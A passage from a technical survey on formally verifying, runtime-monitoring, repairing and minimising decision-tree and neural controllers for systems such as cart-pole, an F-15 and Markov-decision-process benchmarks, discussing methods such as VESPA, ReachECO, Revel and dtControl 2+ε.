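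Suppose a cart-pole controller pushes right when $w\theta+\omega>0$, and $w$ starts at 5. Engineers require it to push right at $\theta=0.1$, $\omega=-0.3$, and left at $\theta=0.05$, $\omega=-0.4$. Any $w$ between 3 and 8 satisfies both requirements. If the method certifies the range from 3.1 to 6.9 and learning raises $w$ to 8.6, the method resets $w$ to 6.9.

In two grid worlds, Anisimov and colleagues guaranteed that networks stayed safe on their original task while learning a new one. A common alternative, which only penalises large changes to important weights, sometimes lost the safe behaviour. But their guarantee requires a finite list of states and covers only one step ahead. In cart-pole, a falling pole may have no safe action left, so engineers would also have to label as unsafe every state from which recovery is impossible.

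The larger limitation for a damaged aircraft is that the guarantee covers only the original task, so it would show only that the controller could still fly the undamaged F-15. *Neural Barriers* (2026) describes a safety controller that instead learns the new conditions as it operates. In physical experiments with wind turbulence, it became less cautious as it collected data, though the results still include small violations of the safety limit.

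Full verification may also be too slow to repeat during operation, so *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) runs a verification check at every training iteration instead.

### Monitoring the conditions at run time

The conditions of extracted rules can also serve as a run-time monitor. At Mach 0.75, an altitude of 20,500, an angle of attack of 2.3 and a sideslip of −0.05, the first F-15 rule applies and gives a cma between 0.346 and 0.409. If the network now outputs 0.25, it has probably changed since extraction. If an input matches no rule, the monitor can instead warn that the rules provide no evidence about that state.

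Both tests are fast, but they can produce many false alarms. If a cell contains 100 independent recorded inputs, the next input from the same conditions has about a 2% chance of falling outside the recorded range of any given variable. With four variables, the chance of falling outside at least one range can reach 8%. Engineers can widen the ranges to reduce false alarms, but the monitor will then take longer to detect a real change.

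In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed a monitor with a proved limit on false alarms. Their barrier certificate $B$ is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state and should not increase on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the probability of ever becoming unsafe from a starting state $s_0$ is at most $B(s_0)$. But the certificate may be wrong, or the system may have changed since training.

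The monitor starts with a score of $M_0=1$ and updates it at every step:

$$M_{t+1}=M_t\,\big(1+\lambda_t\,[B(s_{t+1})-B(s_t)]\big).$$

The factor $\lambda_t$ sets the sensitivity and must be small enough that the score never becomes negative. If the certificate is valid, the score behaves like a gambler's money in a game that is fair or unfavorable to the gambler. A gambler who starts with 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. An alarm at $M_t\ge 1/\alpha$ therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most $\alpha$ per run, however long the run lasts.

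Suppose $\lambda_t$ is always 5 and $B$ rises by 0.02 at every step, so the score grows by 10% each time. With $\alpha=0.05$, the alarm comes after 32 steps, when $B$ has risen by 0.64, but a thousand runs could produce up to 50 false alarms on average. Setting $\alpha=0.001$ reduces that average to at most one, but the alarm then takes 73 steps. $B$ would pass 1 within 50 steps, so the system could already be unsafe when the alarm comes.

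Cao and colleagues also let engineers vary the threshold over time. Lowering it early on can detect problems sooner but allows more false alarms. They stress that an alarm is evidence against the certificate and doesn't predict that the system is about to become unsafe. The absence of an alarm doesn't prove safety either, since the theorem doesn't limit missed alarms. The test uses only the observed values of $B$, so it could also monitor a controller that keeps adapting.

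NASA developed another monitor for its second-generation F-15 controller, which used a different type of network. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues describe this monitor, which calculates a confidence interval for the network's output. In a simulation, the interval widened sharply when a canard failed and narrowed again as the network adapted. A narrow interval suggests learning has settled, but it doesn't show the resulting commands are safe.

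### What an alarm should trigger

Engineers need to decide in advance what happens after an alarm. They could freeze the learning, but this keeps whatever bad estimates caused the alarm. They could return to the last verified rules, but a proof for the undamaged aircraft may no longer apply. A backup controller is better if engineers have proved it safe for the new conditions and the aircraft can still recover.

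The alarm therefore has to come early enough to prevent the violation. Kresse and colleagues point out that blocking the last action beforehand may be too late, because the mistake that caused the violation may have happened many steps earlier. In Cao and colleagues' test on a robot controller that works from images and language, a prepared intervention reduced the number of unsafe runs, and the monitoring took 0.43 milliseconds per step.

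A false alarm may switch off the adaptation just when the aircraft needs it. In Gupta and colleagues' simulations, the network noticeably reduced the sudden pitching after some canard failures but made almost no difference after others, so switching it off would have made the pitching noticeably worse only in the first group. The confidence interval is also widest just after a failure, so a monitor that disabled the network whenever the interval was wide could prevent it from learning to compensate. It might be safer to limit the size of the network's corrections until the interval narrows.

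If alarms repeat in the same situation, the controller needs a lasting correction. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) considers unsafe regions that appear after deployment, such as a new obstacle. A shield can handle a temporary obstacle, but if the obstacle is permanent, the overhead of intervening adds up over many runs. The paper instead proposes repairing the controller and its certificate once, keeping as much of both as possible.

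## How are failing rules revised?

A counterexample shows that a rule set fails, but not how to change it. The one-variable controller from earlier moves a position $x$ by +0.3 if $x\le0$ and by −0.3 otherwise. Every run starts in [−0.2, 0.5], and a position is safe if $|x|\le0.6$. Suppose extraction also produced a faulty rule that takes precedence over the other two: "if $0.4<x\le0.5$, move +0.3".

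The verifier now splits the starting interval at 0.4 as well as at 0, and finds that the piece (0.4, 0.5] moves to (0.7, 0.8], outside the safe range. This failure is real, since a run from 0.45 goes to 0.75. If we change the faulty move to −0.3, the piece goes to (0.1, 0.2]. The verifier then checks the whole starting interval again and finds that every run enters [−0.3, 0.3] and stays there.

### Why a local edit needs a new proof

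Although the edit affects only a seventh of the starting interval, everything needs to be checked again, because changing the action in one region can change which other regions the runs pass through. Suppose we had changed the faulty move to −0.9, and the controller also had the rule "if $x\le-0.4$, move −0.3". The failing positions would land in (−0.5, −0.4], which is safe, but one step later the other rule would move them to (−0.8, −0.7], which is unsafe. That rule's fault did no harm before the edit because no run reached it.

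Counterexamples can reduce the number of verifier calls. Suppose we try the moves +0.3, +0.2, +0.1 and 0 in that order for the faulty rule. The verifier rejects +0.3 and returns the counterexample 0.45. We can then reject +0.2 without calling the verifier, because it would move the position from 0.45 to 0.65. The next move, +0.1, passes because the positions go to (0.5, 0.6] and then back to (0.2, 0.3].

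*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves a general version of this for repairing simple programs. If the candidates and their order are fixed and the verifier is exact, a search that remembers counterexamples finds the same repair as one that doesn't, with no more calls to the verifier. But counterexamples don't add candidates, so if +0.3 and +0.2 were the only moves available, no amount of feedback would produce a safe rule. The first repair to pass may also be poor. A move of +0.1 takes a run from 0.5 to exactly 0.6, so the slightest disturbance would make it unsafe.

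### Repairing a tree by hand

Bastani and colleagues found two ways to repair their 31-node toy Pong tree, which could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. One was the extra test at the top of the tree, which comes before all the others and so can override one bad decision without rearranging the tree below. The other was to leave the tree alone and lengthen the paddle from 8 units to 9, on a screen 30 units wide. They ran the verifier again after each change, and it found no further counterexamples.

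This case was easy because it had one bad region, an obviously better action and a fast verifier. In *Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic* (2020), Alizadeh Alamdari, Avni and colleagues argue that trained trees tend to violate their specifications in many places and are hard to repair by hand without losing performance. Bastani and colleagues left automatic repair to future work.

### Retraining from counterexamples

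VESPA, the method by König and colleagues, automates the repair by retraining the tree near the failures. For cart-pole, each round has four steps:

1. Verify the tree until some box of states leaves the safe set.
2. Take the part of that box outside the safe set and trace it back ten steps, using the recorded actions and the equations of motion in reverse.
3. Retrain the tree with reinforcement learning for 100,000 simulated steps. Start about half of the episodes in the traced-back regions and the rest in the normal starting range.
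4. Verify the new tree. Keep it if the proof covers at least as many steps as before. Otherwise, discard it and retrain the old tree with a different random seed.

For example, if a box leaves the safe set at step 65, the extra training starts from where the box was at step 55, 0.2 seconds earlier. By step 65 the pole or the cart is already past its limit, so training from there would teach the tree nothing. Each episode lasts for the remaining 145 steps of the 200-step horizon.

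If there are $k$ traced-back regions, the probability density for starting an episode in state $s$ is

$$\tfrac12\,q(s)+\frac{1}{2k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}u_i(s),$$

where $q$ is the density of the normal starts and $u_i$ is uniform over region $i$. Every region has the same chance of selection, however small it is, so training covers failures that ordinary episodes would almost never encounter. The normal starts are there to prevent the tree from losing what it has already learned.

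Mountain car needs a longer trace because the verifier can detect a failure to reach the goal only at step 200, but the cause may be the first push. König and colleagues therefore trace these failures back to the start, so half of the training episodes begin at positions that still lack a proof. They keep a new tree if it increases the share of starting intervals with a proof.

Some traced-back regions may contain states that no run visits, because the verifier's boxes are slightly too large. Training there may waste effort, but it can't produce a false proof, since every new tree still has to pass the verifier.

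To measure how much the counterexamples help, König and colleagues ran the same loop with normal starts only. That version still verified every new tree and discarded the worse ones. They ran each version 48 times on cart-pole, for up to 11 rounds, and 60 times on mountain car, for up to five rounds.

| | Before | With counterexamples | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, mean steps proved | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
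| Cart-pole, runs proved for all 200 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cart-pole, mean return | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Mountain car, runs with a full proof | 0 | 53 | 46 |
| Mountain car, mean return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

On cart-pole, the counterexamples mainly sped up progress. The mean number of proved steps reached 85 after two rounds with counterexamples and after ten rounds without them. After three rounds, the version with counterexamples was ahead in 26 of the 48 matched pairs and behind in 5. The final gap is harder to interpret because the verifier had run out of memory in 40 of the runs with counterexamples and 26 of those without, and the true number of safe steps in those runs is unknown.

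Even so, training from normal starts alone added at least 21 steps, compared with at least 29 with counterexamples. Much of the measured improvement therefore came from further training and discarding the trees that did worse in verification.

König and colleagues suggest that the return fell because training episodes ended at step 200, while the return counts 500 steps. That can't be the whole explanation, because the version without counterexamples had the same limit and lost only 19 points, compared with 73 for the version with them. The extra starts near failure probably contributed. The median return after retraining with counterexamples was still 492, so most trees lost little and a minority lost a lot.

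The mountain car experiments produced full proofs, and the return rose. The version with counterexamples ended with a proof in 53 of the 60 pairs of runs, and the version without them did in 46. Both succeeded in 42 pairs, only the version with counterexamples in 11, and only the other in 4. This is limited evidence that counterexamples helped, because if each of the 15 pairs where only one version succeeded were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would happen about 12% of the time. The runs also started from only six distinct trees, so they are not fully independent.

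No theorem guarantees that such a loop will end with a safe controller. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) proves that counterexample-guided repair terminates for some simpler models and shows that it can fail to terminate in a general setting, but leaves the question open for neural networks. VESPA's acceptance rule prevents the proof from getting shorter but doesn't guarantee that it gets longer.

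### Changing only the cells that fail

ReachECO, a repair method by Kresse and colleagues, changes only selected decisions, whereas retraining can change decisions anywhere in the state space. It works on controllers that divide the state space into box-shaped cells and assign one action to each, so each controller is in effect a very long list of interval rules.

The hard part is finding the right cell to change. In the earlier car-following example, a car that closes in at 10 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs a gap of 10 metres to avoid a crash. With 9 metres left, it hasn't crashed yet, but no action can prevent a crash, so the repair has to change a cell the car passed through earlier.

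When the verifier finds a box whose next step is unsafe, ReachECO searches for another action that keeps the box safe for one step. If there is none, it goes back a step and searches for actions that keep the earlier box safe for two steps, and so on. It records states from which every option fails, so that later searches can avoid them.

Two repairs may require different actions in the same cell. A constraint solver looks for one assignment of actions that satisfies all the repairs and stays close to the original controller. If none exists, ReachECO looks for an earlier step at which to intervene. After each change, it resumes verification from the first step that the change could have affected. It returns "unknown" if it gets back to the starting states without finding a safe repair.

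Kresse and colleagues repaired five cruise controllers and proved all of them safe for unlimited time. The mean reward also rose, from 2,434 to 3,861. When they gave ReachECO the boundary beyond which a crash is unavoidable, it changed about 8% of the cells. Retraining the same type of controller on its failures, with the same information, also led to a proof but changed 97% of the cells.

For a docking task, ReachECO changed 3,309 cells, fewer than one in 100,000, in the controller with the most unsafe behaviour in simulation. For a simulated car, it changed 39 cells in 42 seconds. The car had not failed in any of 1,000 test runs. The changes were enough to get a proof, but Kresse and colleagues can't say whether the changed cells had caused rare failures or only false alarms.

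The search takes a lot of computation when the mistake occurs many steps before the failure. In a small version of the cruise-control task, repair took 163 seconds on average without the record of lost states and 29 seconds with it. In a larger version, some searches had to look 11 or more steps ahead, which was feasible only when Kresse and colleagues supplied the crash boundary or restricted the search to full braking.

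### Adding rules that already have a proof

Another approach is to install a rule only after proving it safe. Zhu and colleagues first look for one formula that they can prove safe from every permitted starting state. If they can't find one, they choose a starting state and repeatedly halve the range of states around it until they find a formula they can prove safe for that range. That formula becomes a new branch of the program, and its inductive invariant becomes the branch's condition. They then choose a starting state that no branch covers yet and repeat.

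In this scheme, adding a branch doesn't invalidate the earlier proofs. If the program tests its branches in order, a run that enters the invariant of an earlier branch stays there, whatever branches come later.

Revel, the method that Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, introduced, keeps the controller safe throughout training. It alternates between a neural network and a symbolic controller $g$, which is a list of linear formulas with linear conditions. As in Zhu and colleagues' work, the symbolic controller and its inductive invariant, here called $\phi$, shield the network, but Revel also revises the shield during training. It starts from a safe symbolic controller that someone has written by hand, and repeats three steps:

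1. Train a network to imitate $g$.
2. Improve the network by reinforcement learning while $g$ and $\phi$ stay fixed, so that the combination remains safe.
3. Fit a new $g$ to the improved controller and prove it safe with a new $\phi$.

For the third step, Revel splits one region of $g$ in two and fits a separate formula to each half. Before it adjusts a formula, it proves that all coefficients within a range around the current ones are safe. If an adjustment moves the coefficients outside that range, Revel moves them back to its edge. The verifier therefore never has to analyse the network.

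The one-variable example shows why revising the shield can help. With the original two rules, the interval [−0.3, 0.5] is an invariant. A shield based on this interval would stop a network from moving to −0.4, although −0.4 is safe. Changing the symbolic controller to "move by $-0.5x$" makes the whole safe range an invariant, so the shield can allow the move.

Anderson and colleagues tested Revel on ten control tasks, and it performed better than a fixed shield on four. Two standard training methods without proofs each violated the safety requirement during training on eight of the ten tasks. One of them, which was designed to limit violations, averaged 9,906 violations per run on a pendulum. Revel's proofs were slow, however, and on eight of the tasks, revising the shield took an average of 87% of the training time.

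VESPA and Revel suit different situations. VESPA lets the tree fail during training, so training has to take place in a simulator, but the result is a single tree that runs without a shield. Revel can train on a real machine if its model includes everything the machine might do. Revel's final controller still contains a network and still needs the shield. Unlike VESPA, Revel also needs a safe controller to start from.

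### Synthesising a controller from extracted advice

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues treat the extracted rules as advice. In their main example, a taxi collects passengers on a 10-by-10 grid and must visit a gas station at least once every 30 steps. They trained the network only to collect passengers, so neither it nor the tree extracted from it accounted for the gas station requirement.

They set up a game between the controller and the environment. In each turn, the environment reveals the region that the taxi is in, and the tree outputs an action for that region. The controller scores a point if it takes that action. An algorithm then computes a strategy that always satisfies the specification and, among such strategies, guarantees the highest score against the worst possible environment. In the one-variable example, such a strategy would not follow the rule to move +0.3 from positions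 between 0.4 and 0.5, but could follow the rules everywhere else.

The network collected 159 passengers on average in 1,000 steps, and a tree of depth 10 collected 147. The controller synthesised from that tree's advice collected 122 and always reached the gas station in time. An ordinary synthesised controller, which nothing directs to collect passengers, would visit the gas station and collect none.

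Better advice did not produce a better controller. A small forest of trees collected 154 passengers on its own, but the controller built from it collected 96. The algorithm maximises the guaranteed number of agreements with the advice, not the number of passengers collected. A controller can agree often and still choose wrong actions in the states that matter most, as the corridor example for VIPER showed.

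Synthesis works well for a requirement that was missing from training, because nobody has to find and repair each violation. But someone has to supply a finite division of the state space that is fine enough to express the requirement and coarse enough for the game to be solved. VESPA doesn't need this division, though it may never reach a full proof.

### Deciding what to change

If engineers plan to install the rules, and a real run confirms the counterexample, they should usually change the rules. They can edit a single bad region by hand if the remedy is obvious. If the rules fail in many places, they need to retrain or search through the cells. If no real run fails, a more precise verifier may be enough, but changing a few cells can take less work, as with the simulated car.

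If engineers plan to install the network, they should first replay the counterexample on it. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues used a solver to find runs of six to nine steps in which an extracted forest made the taxi collect a more distant passenger first. Between 77% and 90% of these runs also occurred with the network, depending on the passenger and the length of the run. The rest occurred only with the extracted rules, so changing the network because of them would be pointless. If the failure does occur with the network, the network needs retraining or a shield, because repairing the rules won't remove the failure.

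Changing the specification is right when the specification doesn't match what people need. It may be impossible to meet, like the cart-pole range that includes poles already certain to fall. It may also omit a requirement, as in the steel mill, where the controller passed three safety proofs and then repeated the same useless action. Relaxing a requirement only because the controller fails it would produce a proof that doesn't show the controller does what people need. Anderson and colleagues warn that inexpert users may trust a system too much if they have specified it badly.

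When a specification becomes stricter, a controller needs a new proof even if it met the old specification. Gross had language models write six taxi networks that completed two jobs with probability 1. When the requirement became three jobs, four of the networks met it with probability 1 and the other two with probability 0. The old requirement did not cover what should happen after the second job.

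The network may still not need retraining. Zhu and colleagues tightened a pendulum's angle limit from 90° to 30°, as a self-balancing vehicle might require, and kept the old network. Without a new shield, the network broke the new limit in 41 of 1,000 runs. Adding one prevented every violation and required intervening in only 414 of 5 million decisions.

Sometimes the machine has to change. If the car in the earlier example can detect the vehicle ahead only at 8 metres, no rule can prevent a crash at a closing speed of 10 metres per second. A longer-range sensor, or brakes that slow the car by more than 6.25 metres per second squared, would make a safe rule possible. An "unknown" from ReachECO is weaker evidence that the machine is at fault, because the cause may be imprecise sets or too few candidate actions. A better machine can also make up for a bad rule, as the longer paddle did in Pong,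 but the proof then holds only for machines with the longer paddle.

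## How small can the rule set be?

Many repairs add rules, such as the extra test Bastani and colleagues added in toy Pong. A larger tree takes longer to read and, as explained earlier, longer to verify. When Kohler and colleagues ran a network verifier on 500 random queries per task, its running time rose steeply with controller size. However, they tested only small neural networks, not trees.

Researchers measure size in different ways. A tree with $n$ leaves has $n-1$ tests and $2n-1$ nodes, so the same tree can be reported as having 32 leaves, 31 tests or 63 nodes.

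### Why the smallest tree is hard to find

Suppose a machine has one normal state, six fault states and three sensors. Sensor A detects faults 1 to 4, sensor B detects faults 1, 2 and 5, and sensor C detects faults 3, 4 and 6. The controller has to keep the machine running in the normal state and stop it in every fault state. Each test in the controller's tree reads one sensor.

No sensor responds in the normal state, so that state takes the "no" branch at every test. Each fault must leave this path at some test, or it would end in the same leaf as the normal state. So the tests on the path must together detect all six faults. B and C do, so the smallest tree has two tests.

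CART, the standard tree-fitting algorithm, does not find this tree if all seven states are equally common. It starts with A, which separates the most faults, and still needs B for fault 5 and C for fault 6.

Choosing the fewest sensors that detect every fault is an example of the set cover problem, which is NP-complete. Checking a proposed choice is quick, but no known method finds the smallest one quickly in every case. With 30 sensors there are more than a billion choices. Any set cover problem can be turned into a tree problem, so a fast method for finding the smallest tree would also solve set cover quickly. Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that constructing optimal decision trees is NP-complete.

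Copying a given controller exactly can also require a much larger tree than performing the task optimally. A system often has many optimal controllers, and a model checker returns just one of them. Andriushchenko and colleagues found cases where some optimal controller fits into a tree of depth 2, but the one computed by Storm, a probabilistic model checker, doesn't fit into a tree of depth 5.

### Allowing a small loss

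The 2021 version of dtControl reproduces a controller's decision in every state. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) presents an extension that leaves out decisions with little or no effect on the result. Engineers supply a finite model with known transition probabilities, and Storm computes an optimal controller from it, so the extension doesn't start from a trained network.

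Let $V(s_0)$ be the best value that any controller can achieve from the initial state, such as the highest probability of reaching a goal. Let $V^{T}(s_0)$ be the value that the tree achieves. The tree is $\varepsilon$-optimal if

$$|V^{T}(s_0)-V(s_0)|\le\varepsilon.$$

If the best probability is 0.95 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the tree must reach the goal with probability at least 0.94. Only the probability from the initial state counts, so the tree may act badly in states that runs rarely enter.

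The choice of $\varepsilon$ is therefore critical for safety. If the best controller collides in one run in a million, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 permits a tree that collides in 1% of runs, about 10,000 times as often.

Before building the tree, the tool drops a state if any of these conditions holds:

- No run can reach the state from the initial state while the controller keeps to the permitted actions.
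- Every available action in the state is permitted.
- The best and worst possible behaviour from that state onwards differ in value by no more than $\varepsilon$.
- Every run from the state reaches the same later state, whatever the controller does on the way, and collects the same reward before it gets there.

Once a run enters a state covered by the third condition, it can lose at most $\varepsilon$ in total from then on, however many more such states it visits.

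If the tool permitted every action with the best value, the controller might never reach its goal. Suppose a robot has to leave a building with two rooms, each with an exit and a door to the other room. Every action has a value of 1, because the robot can still leave later, but if it always takes the connecting door, it never leaves. For goals like this, the tool permits an action only if it has the best value and some chance of bringing the robot closer to the goal. If all the actions in a state have the same value, it also permits a random choice among them, which gets the robot out eventually.

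After these reductions, the tree in Kinská and colleagues' experiments typically had to reproduce decisions in fewer than 1% of a model's states, though in one case it was a third.

### Checking each pruned tree

The tool builds the tree from the top down, much like CART, and then prunes it:

1. For each test that leads to two leaves, make a copy of the tree with a single leaf in place of the test. The states that arrive there vote on its action, and more important states have more weight.
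2. Use Storm to calculate the value of each copy in the model.
3. If the best copy is still $\varepsilon$-optimal, keep it and repeat. Otherwise, stop.

The vote in the first step is only a guess, but the second step rejects bad guesses because its calculation covers every possible run of the model. Many such calculations take a lot of computing power, and Kinská and colleagues pruned only trees with fewer than 50 nodes. Pruning reduced the average size of those trees by between half and just over three-quarters.

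The checks can also expose numerical errors. On ten benchmarks with $\varepsilon=0$, a second calculation showed that Storm's supposedly optimal controller didn't quite achieve the value Storm had reported, so the tool stopped without producing a tree.

The paper's main example is a robot on a hillside grid that has to reach a place in need of repair without hitting obstacles. Whichever way it tries to move, it has a 10% chance of sliding south instead. The older tool needs a tree of 33 nodes to describe the optimal controller in every state, but some of those decisions are irrelevant. For example, the robot never enters the column $x=0$ under this controller, so the tree doesn't need rules for it. Leaving out the irrelevant decisions reduces the tree to 21 nodes without any loss.

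With a permitted loss of 0.001, five nodes are enough. In words, the tree is:

```
at the right-hand border?
   yes: go down
   no:  at the top border?
           yes: go right
           no:  go up
```

The rule set isn't optimal. In some places the robot keeps trying to go up when moving right would be safer, and it may slide into an obstacle. On average, this adds at most one failure per thousand runs.

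### The comparison on 38 benchmarks

Kinská and colleagues tested the tool on 38 benchmarks, mostly models of communication protocols. Of these, 34 had between 40,000 and 500,000 states. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, 30 of the 38 trees had at most 15 nodes, and 18 had only one. With $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, 28 had at most 15 nodes. With $\varepsilon=0$, that number fell to 15, partly because the tool gave no result on ten benchmarks.

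The new trees were always smaller than those from the older tool, and less than a hundredth of the size on 12 benchmarks. The strongest competitor was dtNESt, which repeatedly replaces parts of a dtControl tree with smaller ones. The new trees were at most half the size of dtNESt's on 23 benchmarks and less than a tenth of the size on 10.

These figures somewhat overstate the new tool's advantage. They use its smallest tree from 12 runs with different settings, and dtNESt had to find trees without any loss because it mostly failed when a loss was allowed. However, the new tool also produced smaller trees on most benchmarks when run with a selection of three settings within the same 20-minute limit as dtNESt.

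The table shows the number of nodes in three of the cases.

| System | dtControl 2 | dtNESt | dtControl 2+ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five processes competing for a resource | 171,373 | no result | 1 |
| Two stations sharing a bus | 125 | 25 | 5, or 3 with ε = 0.01 |
| Ten processes passing tokens until one is left | 1,317 | 719 | 1 |

In the token system, every order of activating the processes eventually leaves exactly one token with probability 1, so the 1,317 nodes described choices that made no difference. Trees extracted from networks may be too large for the same reason, because a network has to choose an action even where the choice doesn't matter. VIPER deals with this by giving such states no weight in training.

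Not every controller can be made this small. One of the consensus benchmarks still needed 435 nodes with $\varepsilon=0.01$.

A one-node tree also doesn't show which actions are available in each state. A reader needs to know this to predict what the controller will do, because the tree names only one action and the controller chooses randomly wherever that action is unavailable.

The pruning procedure needs only a tree and a finite model, so engineers could try it on a tree extracted from a network. Kinská and colleagues did not test this. For a continuous system such as cart-pole, engineers would first have to build a finite model that accounts for everything the real system can do.

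### Exact search

dtPaynt, the tool that Andriushchenko and colleagues developed in 2025, searches for the best tree up to a chosen depth. It also requires a finite model. It starts with the set of all trees of that depth and proceeds as follows:

1. Find the best controller that uses only the choices available in the current set, without requiring it to fit into one tree. No tree in the set can do better.
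2. If this controller is no better than the best tree found so far, discard the whole set.
3. Otherwise, use an SMT solver to look for a tree that represents the controller. The unknowns are the variable and threshold in each test and the action at each leaf. If the solver finds a tree, record it and finish with this set.
4. If there is no such tree, divide the set into smaller ones and repeat the procedure on each.

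In the slippery maze described earlier, no tree of depth 2 can represent the best controller. The search can then consider trees that first move the robot up separately from those that first move it right. It returns the slightly slower depth-2 tree and a proof that no other tree of that depth is faster.

Exact search can also shrink a tree that another tool has built. For a model with 1.5 million states, Andriushchenko and colleagues reduced a dtControl tree from 236 tests to 22 and lost less than 1% of the performance. For a consensus protocol, they found a tree that achieved 93% of the optimal performance with 10 tests, about 38 times fewer than dtControl's tree had.

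The search is guaranteed to find the best tree only if it finishes. In Kinská and colleagues' comparison, dtPaynt solved 15 of the 38 benchmarks and produced larger trees than dtControl 2+ε in nine cases. Some of dtPaynt's trees were not the smallest possible, which Kinská and colleagues attribute to an internal time limit or a programming error.

### Pruning trees extracted from networks

Ringer and Tokic start from trained networks and need only a simulator. They compared three ways of pruning the extracted trees. One limits their depth, and another removes tests when nearly all the recorded states at a node have the same action. The third, which worked best on most tasks, counts how often runs visit each node. It removes a batch of the least visited nodes and measures the return. If the return is too low, it splits the batch in half and tries each half separately.

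The return after step $i$ has to be at least

$$\min\big(\max(R_{i-1}-\Delta,\;\Phi),\;R_0-\Delta\big),$$

where $R_0$ is the original return, $R_{i-1}$ the return after the previous step, $\Delta$ the largest loss allowed in one step and $\Phi$ the lowest acceptable return. Suppose a cart-pole tree starts at 500, with $\Delta=10$ and $\Phi=450$. If its return has fallen to 485, the next tree must score at least 475. Small losses can therefore accumulate, but only down to 450.

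In one cart-pole run, the last pruning step reduced the tree from eight leaves to six without hurting its performance. On Lunar Lander with continuous actions, the return fell from 237 with 1,024 leaves to 137 with 121, then rose to 206 with the 32-leaf tree described earlier. Returns varied widely within each of these tests, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Pruning the least visited nodes can make a tree unsafe because an emergency rule may be among them. Ringer and Tokic recognise that some rarely visited nodes are essential and rely on the measured return to avoid pruning them. But a measured return can miss rare failures, as König and colleagues' cart-pole trees showed. Kinská and colleagues' method also sacrifices rare cases, but it calculates the total loss and keeps it below a chosen limit. A tree pruned by measured return needs a new safety proof.

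### Short trees with complicated tests

The number of nodes is a fair measure of readability only if the trees use similar tests. The two-test cart-pole tree from earlier has five nodes. We can reduce it to three by combining the tests into one, "is $\theta>0.01$ and $\omega\ge0$?", but the reader still has to check the same two conditions. We can reduce any tree with two actions to three nodes in this way, by joining all the paths to one of the actions with OR, but the resulting test could be a page long.

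Linear tests can make a tree shorter but each test harder to follow. Kohler and colleagues cite studies from 2010 and 2011 in which people found ordinary trees easier to understand than models that involve equations, such as linear formulas and oblique trees. dtControl 2+ε can take tests from the conditions in the system model's description, but these may be familiar only to the engineer who wrote it.

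The number of variables also limits how simple a controller can be. Kohler and colleagues tried to predict their two measures of reading effort from the properties of each task. The number of state variables was the most important predictor of both, with 81% of the total importance for the time needed to compute an action and 36% for program length. Neither measure reflects whether the variables mean anything to the reader.

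### Do people understand small trees?

Few studies have tested extracted trees on people. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning. Participants saw a decision tree and states from the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, and had to work out which action the tree would choose. After four questions, they rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, describe the same design with 50 participants.

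*ReShap* presents the accuracy, response times and trust ratings only as charts. The study used just one tree and no other form of rules, so it can't show that trees are easier to follow than other forms, or that small trees are easier to follow than large ones.

The tree's variables are 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the game's images. In one of the four questions, feature 12 is 6,892.513, feature 4 is 765.015 and feature 2 is 6,187.522. With the tree that Qian and Zhao describe, the answer takes three comparisons:

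```
feature 12 ≤ 14,173.283?   yes
feature 4  ≤  2,304.729?   yes
feature 2  ≤  6,694.608?   yes
choose action 7
```

Anyone who can compare numbers can answer this without knowing what the features measure or what action 7 does. A correct answer shows that the person can follow a path, but not that they would recognise a dangerous rule. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features have no explicit meaning. They had a language model explain the decisions, but its explanation for one state only restated which features were above or below their thresholds.

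It is also unclear which tree the 50 participants saw. The new tree in *ReShap* begins with a test on feature 13, but the printed questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12. These values fit the 2025 tree, so the questions were probably about that one. *ReShap* shows its trees only to a depth of three but reports the performance of the full trees, so someone who follows a printed tree correctly may still predict the wrong action.

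A path of the same length is much easier to interpret when its variables are meaningful. In Qian and colleagues' tree for Lunar Lander, one path tests whether the vertical velocity is at most −0.05, the angular velocity is at most 0.02, and the vertical velocity is at most −0.1. The third test makes the first unnecessary, so the rule is to fire the main engine if the craft is falling at 0.1 or faster and its angular velocity is at most 0.02. An engineer can judge whether that rule is sensible.

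A more useful study would ask people to find a fault in a tree or predict where it will fail, and vary the tree's size and the type of test. Marton and colleagues did something like this informally when they predicted a failure from their grid-world tree. But they were experts reading a tree their own method had produced, so their success is weak evidence of how well other engineers would do.

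## What if the controller has memory?

The rules so far choose an action from the current state alone, which works only if the sensors measure everything the controller needs. Suppose a cart-pole controller receives the pole's angle but not its angular velocity, and the pole leans 0.05 radians to the right. If the previous reading was 0.04, the pole is falling and the controller should push right. If it was 0.06, the pole is swinging back toward upright, and the two-test tree from earlier would push left. A rule that tests only the current angle must choose the same push in both cases.

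One extra reading solves this problem, and a rule can include it as another variable. Verma and colleagues' programs did this with the last five readings. Other tasks need information from further back. Suppose a robot has to patrol a corridor of 100 cells from end to end. Its sensor recognises the two ends, but the 98 cells between them look identical. Halfway along, the last five readings are all "middle", so they don't show which end the robot visited last.

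Researchers model such tasks as partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. Each state $s$ produces an observation $O(s)$, several states can produce the same one, and the controller receives only the observation. The usual learned controller for a POMDP is a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers called the hidden state from one step to the next:

$$h_t=g(h_{t-1},o_t),\qquad a_t=\pi(h_t).$$

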